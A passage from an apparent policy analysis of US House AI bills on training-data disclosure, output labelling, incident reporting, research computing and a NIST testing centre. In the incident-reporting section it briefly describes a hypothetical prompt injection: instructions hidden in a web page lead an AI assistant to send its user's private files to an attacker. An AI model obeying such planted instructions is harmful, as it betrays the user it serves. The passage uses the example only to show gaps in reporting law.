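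Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, argued that the 2026 bill would mainly create "further avenues for litigation". Neither version gives private parties a new right to sue, but a copyright owner who learns what a model was trained on can better judge whether to sue under existing law. The 2023 sponsors openly wanted this, so Levine's criticism fits their bill better than the 2026 one, although the 2026 sponsors still say their bill would be useful to artists. Whether more lawsuits would be bad depends on whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, which a disclosure rule doesn't settle.

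Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute analyst who had praised the task force's report, told Bloomberg Government that companies might welcome a federal standard but distrust the FTC to write it, as critics accuse the agency of becoming politicised. The fixed list in the 2026 bill partly addresses this concern by leaving commissioners less to decide. Companies also want one federal rule in place of several state ones, but the bill contains no clause overriding state law.

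Supporters such as Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expect disclosure to make companies compete on safety. This could happen if customers, journalists or researchers read the disclosures and act on them. Neither bill sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer could accurately report poor test results and still comply.

The task force's report gives arguments for and against making developers disclose training data (pages 126 to 128) but does not take a side. Its intellectual property recommendations are to clarify the law and to counter harmful deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI (pages 135 and 136). The recommendation closest to Beyer's bill is in the civil rights chapter, where the task force suggests exploring transparency for people subject to AI-assisted decisions (page 85). The task force does not ask Congress for a disclosure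 mandate in any of these recommendations.

The civil rights recommendation also concerns different information. Someone who is refused a loan needs to know that the bank used AI and why it turned them down, and a summary of a model's training data would contain neither. On the four questions set out earlier, H.R. 6881 requires regular reviews, uses an existing agency and fills a gap in federal law, but it goes well beyond what the task force recommended.

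### Labels on AI output

A label shows people that an image or recording came from an AI system, but not how the developer built that system. Eshoo introduced a labelling bill, H.R. 7766, on 21 March 2024 with Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and two Democrats, Beyer and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Tech Policy Press notes in *Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act* that Dunn was also on the task force.

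The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would require anyone who offers the public an application that generates images, video or audio to build a machine-readable label into its output. The label need not be visible or audible. The provider would have to take reasonable steps to stop others from removing it, and would have to let users add details such as the model's name and the date. Large online platforms would have to show users the information in the label and could not remove it. A platform counts as large if it has at least $50 million in annual revenue, or had 25 million monthly users in at least three of the past twelve months.

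NIST would first set up expert groups to help develop technical standards, and the FTC would have two years to write rules. The duties would begin 90 days after the rules took effect. Companies could also comply by following industry guidelines that the FTC had approved. For text, which is harder to label, the bill provides only for work on standards.

One of the sponsors' examples shows a gap in the scheme. Their findings mention the early 2024 robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire voters from voting. If the caller had used a commercial application, the recording would have carried a hidden label. But nobody would have had to tell the voters about the label, because a telephone call is not an online platform. Investigators might still have found it in a copy of the recording.

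A scammer who runs a model privately could avoid the label, because the duty falls on people who make an application available to others. Platforms would have to pass on existing labels but would not have to look for unlabelled fakes. If people came to expect labels, they might trust an unlabelled fake more than they do now.

The bill gained 15 cosponsors but did not get past a subcommittee, according to ProPublica's *H.R.7766*. Foushee took it up after Eshoo left Congress. The title of her April 2026 draft still included the aim to "ensure" that AI-made audio and images carried a disclosure. On 19 May she introduced the new *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 8893, with a title that referred only to standards and guidelines. The Science Committee approved an amended version on 25 June, according to *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling,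 Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026). In *H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (House Science Committee Republicans), the committee's majority describes the bill as support for NIST's research, testing and standards, and mentions no duties for companies.

The narrower bill went only to the Science Committee, whereas the 2024 version had also gone to Energy and Commerce. The single referral probably made a markup easier to get. The labelling idea advanced only after the sponsors had dropped its main requirement, at least from the bill's title.

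### Voluntary reports of flaws and incidents

Disclosure under the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9720, was voluntary in the bill as introduced. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat who was not on the task force, introduced it on 20 September 2024 with Obernolte and Beyer. The bill concerns problems with AI systems, including those that occur after release, which a description of training data would not reveal.

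The *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) has two parts. Under the first, NIST would work to include AI weaknesses in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. A weakness could be included even if people trigger it only by accident. NIST would also have to identify any AI flaws that don't suit a catalogue designed for ordinary software and develop other ways of handling them.

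In the second part, NIST would bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to consider a system for reporting serious AI incidents. They would draw up common definitions, distinguish security incidents from safety incidents, and assess whether voluntary tracking would be worth its cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years. The bill gives NIST no new enforcement power, and all of the work depends on Congress funding it.

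Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page sends the attacker its user's private files. The database could eventually list this kind of weakness, and the theft might count as a serious security incident, but the developer would not have to report either to anyone. Beyer's 2026 transparency bill would not change this, because it calls for developers to describe their procedures for monitoring incidents, not to report each one.

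The Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reported two doubts about it. NIST was already behind on the database and had paused some of its analysis that February, so AI flaws would add to the backlog unless Congress paid for more staff. Ross acknowledged the problem and said members were looking for the money. Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, supported the bill but wanted Congress itself to define terms such as a "substantial" security incident, because the Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. His objection would have applied more strongly to H.R. 6881, which would have let the FTC penalise companies under equally vague terms.

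Obernolte said he would fight for a vote in the full House that year, but the bill expired without one. A 2026 successor, H.R. 9333, would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws, according to *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (House Science Committee Republicans). The 2024 bill called only for an assessment of whether such a programme would be worthwhile.

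## Public computing for research and a federal centre for AI testing

The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077, would have given university researchers and other outsiders access to the computing power and data that AI research requires. Eshoo sponsored the bill with Beyer, Obernolte and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican. It got through committee, unlike the bills on nuclear launch and foundation models. H.R. 9497, in which the task force's co-chairs proposed a federal centre for testing AI, also got through committee. Neither bill would have restricted what an AI company could build or sell.

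### Computing power for researchers outside the big companies

The sponsors of the CREATE AI Act worried that only very large technology companies could afford the computers and data for leading AI research. An expert group that Congress had set up to study the problem, separate from the House task force, recommended a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2023. The *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (AGORA, 2023) would have given the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, one year to establish it.

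As far as Congress provided the money, the NAIRR would have offered:

- computing power, on dedicated machines or through cloud companies, and access to AI models through a programming interface
- datasets, including a public collection where researchers could share data, code and models
- training and technical support
- access to testbeds, where researchers can measure how well an AI system performs

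Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could use the NAIRR if they belonged to a university, a non-profit organisation, a federal agency or a federally funded research centre. Small businesses would qualify only if they had already received federal funding. The sponsors excluded anyone working for certain foreign governments, including those of China and Russia. Basic access would be free, and users could pay for more.

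A committee of federal agencies, chaired by the director of the White House science office, would approve the NAIRR's operating plan and request its budget. An office at the NSF with at least three full-time employees would choose an outside organisation to run the service, review its work every year and replace it if it performed poorly. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, called this a "diffuse approach to funding, oversight, and authority". The description is fair, since the 2023 text authorized no specific sum and let each agency on the committee decide what to contribute.

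### What the committee changed

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, offered a substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text of a bill. By then the NSF had been running a pilot of the NAIRR since January 2024. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024) differs from the original mainly on money, timing and safety research.

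| | Original text (2023) | Lofgren's substitute (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When the NAIRR starts | Within one year | If the NSF's director judges the pilot successful |
| Money authorized | No sum | $430 million a year, fiscal years 2025 to 2030 |
| Chair of the agencies' committee | White House science office | That office, the NSF and a rotating third agency |
| Computing for projects on safety, ethics and similar topics | A "significant percentage" every year | No set share |
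| Priority for those projects when computing is short | Required | Optional |
| Review and audit of research for safety, privacy and ethics | Required | Required |
| Guidance on scientific integrity, with anonymous reporting of violations | Required | Removed |

The authorized total is about $2.6 billion over six years, roughly what the expert group had proposed. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. The office of Senator Heinrich, the New Mexico Democrat who led the Senate version, acknowledged in a fact sheet that a full NAIRR depended on those later appropriations.

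Making the NAIRR depend on a successful pilot fits with legislating in steps. However, Lofgren's text does not define success or set a date for the decision, so an NSF director who disliked the programme could have delayed it indefinitely. The text also identifies the pilot by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation would not have cancelled the NAIRR, but the decision to build it would have fallen to an agency under the president who had revoked the order.

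The committee approved the substitute by voice vote on 11 September 2024, after adding technical corrections that the White House science office had requested. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, Lofgren said her changes would give the NSF more flexibility but did not discuss the loss of the guaranteed share for safety and ethics projects.

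### Is it a safety bill?

The CREATE AI Act could make AI safer only through the research it supports. For example, a university team might want to test whether a few hours of extra training can remove the safeguards from an open model. The team would need more computing power than most departments own, but far less than a company uses to build a leading model. The NAIRR could supply that computing power, and the team could publish results that the model's developer might have preferred not to disclose.

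The NAIRR would be less useful to a team studying how a leading company's closed model works internally. A programming interface lets researchers send requests to a model and read its answers, but it doesn't normally let them examine the model's parameters. The bill also wouldn't give the NSF power to make a company supply a model at all.

A small firm with an earlier federal grant could use the same computers to make a more capable model, with no safety purpose. The bill's effect on safety therefore depends heavily on who gets the computing time. The 2023 text reserved a "significant percentage" for projects on safety, security, privacy, ethics and civil rights. But the sponsors set no number and also counted other topics that showed a project was "in the public interest", so a project on crop disease could arguably have qualified. Even so, a safety researcher could have cited that clause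 when applying for time, while the substitute left the NSF to decide whether to give such work priority.

At the markup, Obernolte made a different argument for the bill. He said that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost over $100 million to train and that the next generation of leading models would probably cost over $1 billion. Universities publish their work and check each other's results, and he feared that this openness would disappear if they could no longer take part. But by his figures, $430 million a year shared among many projects would not be enough for universities to build models that match the largest companies'. The money would go much further in testing and modifying existing models, which is where outside researchers could do most for safety.

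### The pilot and the task force's advice

The task force described the pilot on pages 60 to 62 of its report. The pilot had $30 million in fiscal year 2024, about a fourteenth of the annual sum in Lofgren's substitute. The NSF made 35 awards at first and later more than 100. These figures show that researchers wanted the service and that the NSF could run a small one, but not how much safety research it produced.

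Beyer said the report "recommends codifying" the NAIRR, or establishing it by law, and that the CREATE AI Act would do so, according to the Augusta Free Press. He overstated the recommendation. The task force mentioned the bill by name, but on page 74 it asked Congress only to monitor the pilot and examine the NAIRR. On the four questions set out at the start, the bill does well on structure because it builds on an existing agency and a pilot that rested only on executive action, but it goes further than the task force advised.

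### The co-chairs' testing centre

Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September 2024, with Lofgren and the committee's chairman, Oklahoma Republican Frank Lucas, as cosponsors. The committee approved the bill two days later.

The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (US Congress, 2024) would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability under the head of NIST, mainly to improve the science of measuring whether AI systems are reliable, secure and safe. The centre could have tested what AI systems can do and developed methods for others to use, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. It would have had to study situations in which AI could threaten economic or national security, and support research on risks over several timescales. A consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups would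 have advised it.

NIST was already doing similar work through the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in late 2023 without specific legislation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. H.R. 9497 would have written the institute's work into law under a new name. The centre would have closed after six years unless Congress renewed it, which makes this bill more open to revision than most of the others.

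The sponsors gave the head of NIST no new enforcement powers and said that nothing in the section should require companies to share data. They also barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information it had provided for the centre's work.

Suppose a developer voluntarily gives the centre an unreleased model, and the testers find that it can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The centre could tell the developer and suggest better safeguards, but it could not delay the release, require another test or make the developer keep cooperating.

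It is less clear whether another agency could act on the result. The ban covers information "shared by" a company or provided to NIST, and the centre produced the test result itself. But the centre could run the test only because the company had shared its model, so the company would have a good argument that the ban applied. The sponsors could have settled this by mentioning test results.

The centre could test released models without a developer's help, by downloading open ones and paying to use many closed ones. Information gathered this way would probably fall outside the ban. The centre would be in its weakest position before a model's release, when a warning is most useful.

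A reasonable argument for the ban is that companies will tell a testing body much more if they know their openness won't lead to a penalty. A small scientific agency needs their help because they understand their models best. But the ban might also prevent a regulator from using the best evidence of a danger. That drawback would be easier to accept if another law required companies to report serious risks, but Congress had passed no such law.

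The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted much stricter rules for advanced AI, also supported it. They could agree because the bill would have produced knowledge they all wanted, without deciding what the government should do with it.

On page 74 of its report, the task force asked Congress to consider supporting work on testing and evaluating AI. H.R. 9497 fits this recommendation very closely, although the word "consider" commits Congress to little. A similar Senate bill, S. 4178, proposed an institute instead of a centre. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) pointed out that the bill did not make clear which agency's director would establish it. The two chambers never agreed on a text.

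### Why the committee liked these bills, and what critics missed

The committee approved nine AI bills on 11 September, all by voice vote. Others dealt with AI education, small businesses and standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Lucas supported the bills because, he said, "They don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements" and they would help American businesses and workers compete. One of the nine, H.R. 9466 by Lieu and Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, concerned how developers describe their AI systems. Lucas compared it to nutrition labels, but it relied on voluntary guidance, whereas Beyer's transparency bill would have set mandatory requirements for developers.

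Lofgren voted for H.R. 9497 but had two complaints, the first of which was about money. The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 only, although the centre was supposed to last six years. Lofgren said that this "significantly underfunds" the work and that NIST was already short of resources. CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the official cost estimate, notes that the bill would also have extended NIST's power to hire experts outside the normal process, moving its expiry from 2027 to 2029. This would have helped with recruitment, but NIST would still have needed money for salaries and computers.

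She also objected that the sponsors had dropped "Safety Institute" from the centre's name, which she thought would cause needless confusion at home and abroad even if the mission stayed the same. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, persuaded the committee to add labour organisations to the list of outside partners. None of these members asked for mandatory testing, so the committee debated how well to equip a voluntary centre.

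Lieu had already proposed binding rules for the government's own use of AI in the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, H.R. 6936, which he introduced in January 2024 with Beyer and two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. The bill would have required federal agencies to follow a NIST framework, published in 2023 for voluntary use, that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. A benefits agency that used AI to flag suspicious claims, for example, would have had to manage the risk of wrongly accusing people, but a private insurer doing the same would have had no new duty unless it sold its system to the government. The bill was not among the nine that the committee took up.

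### The bills return

Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act as H.R. 2385 in March 2025, after Eshoo left Congress. In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), CRA described the text as similar to the earlier version but expected new difficulties under the Trump administration. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill in 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

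The Science Committee approved an amended H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Obernolte again warned that advanced research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action by early September, shortly before the House's election recess.

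The testing centre had changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Congress had still not established it in law. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, a broad House bill of 2026, would have done so under the new name, with a statement of purpose that closely follows H.R. 9497.

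Obernolte's bill to establish the centre moved faster. The committee approved it unanimously on the same day as H.R. 2385. The bill would rename the organisation again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* reuses the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability" from the 2024 bill.

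By 2026 Obernolte had come to agree with Lofgren about the centre's budget. His bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum that Congress had provided for 2026. He called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment lifting a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The new chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, promised to work on the budget figure before the bill reached the floor.

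Obernolte and Lieu also worked together on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025, which would protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangerous flaws in AI systems. It could lead employees to disclose some of the information that H.R. 9497 would have let companies withhold. In November 2025 Lieu and Neal Dunn, a sponsor of the labelling bill, proposed heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI.

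In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would establish both CAISI and the NAIRR in law. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also require developers of the most advanced models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish reports on their models' risks. They would have to hire CAISI-certified auditors to check their compliance. This would give the centre a role in enforcement, which Obernolte's 2024 bill had avoided.

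The draft would override many state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The task force had asked only for a study of preemption. A single bill of this size is also hard to reconcile with the "bite-sized pieces" that Obernolte recommended in 2024, although the three-year limit would make Congress return to the subject. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

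Other members wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a separate bill on audits and transparency reports, drawn from the joint draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By December she had revised it to let the government block dangerous models, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would also let the government block models, and all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which houses NIST. Under H.R. 9497, by contrast, a developer could have ignored the centre's findings and released its model. None of the three proposals had become law by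 early December 2026.
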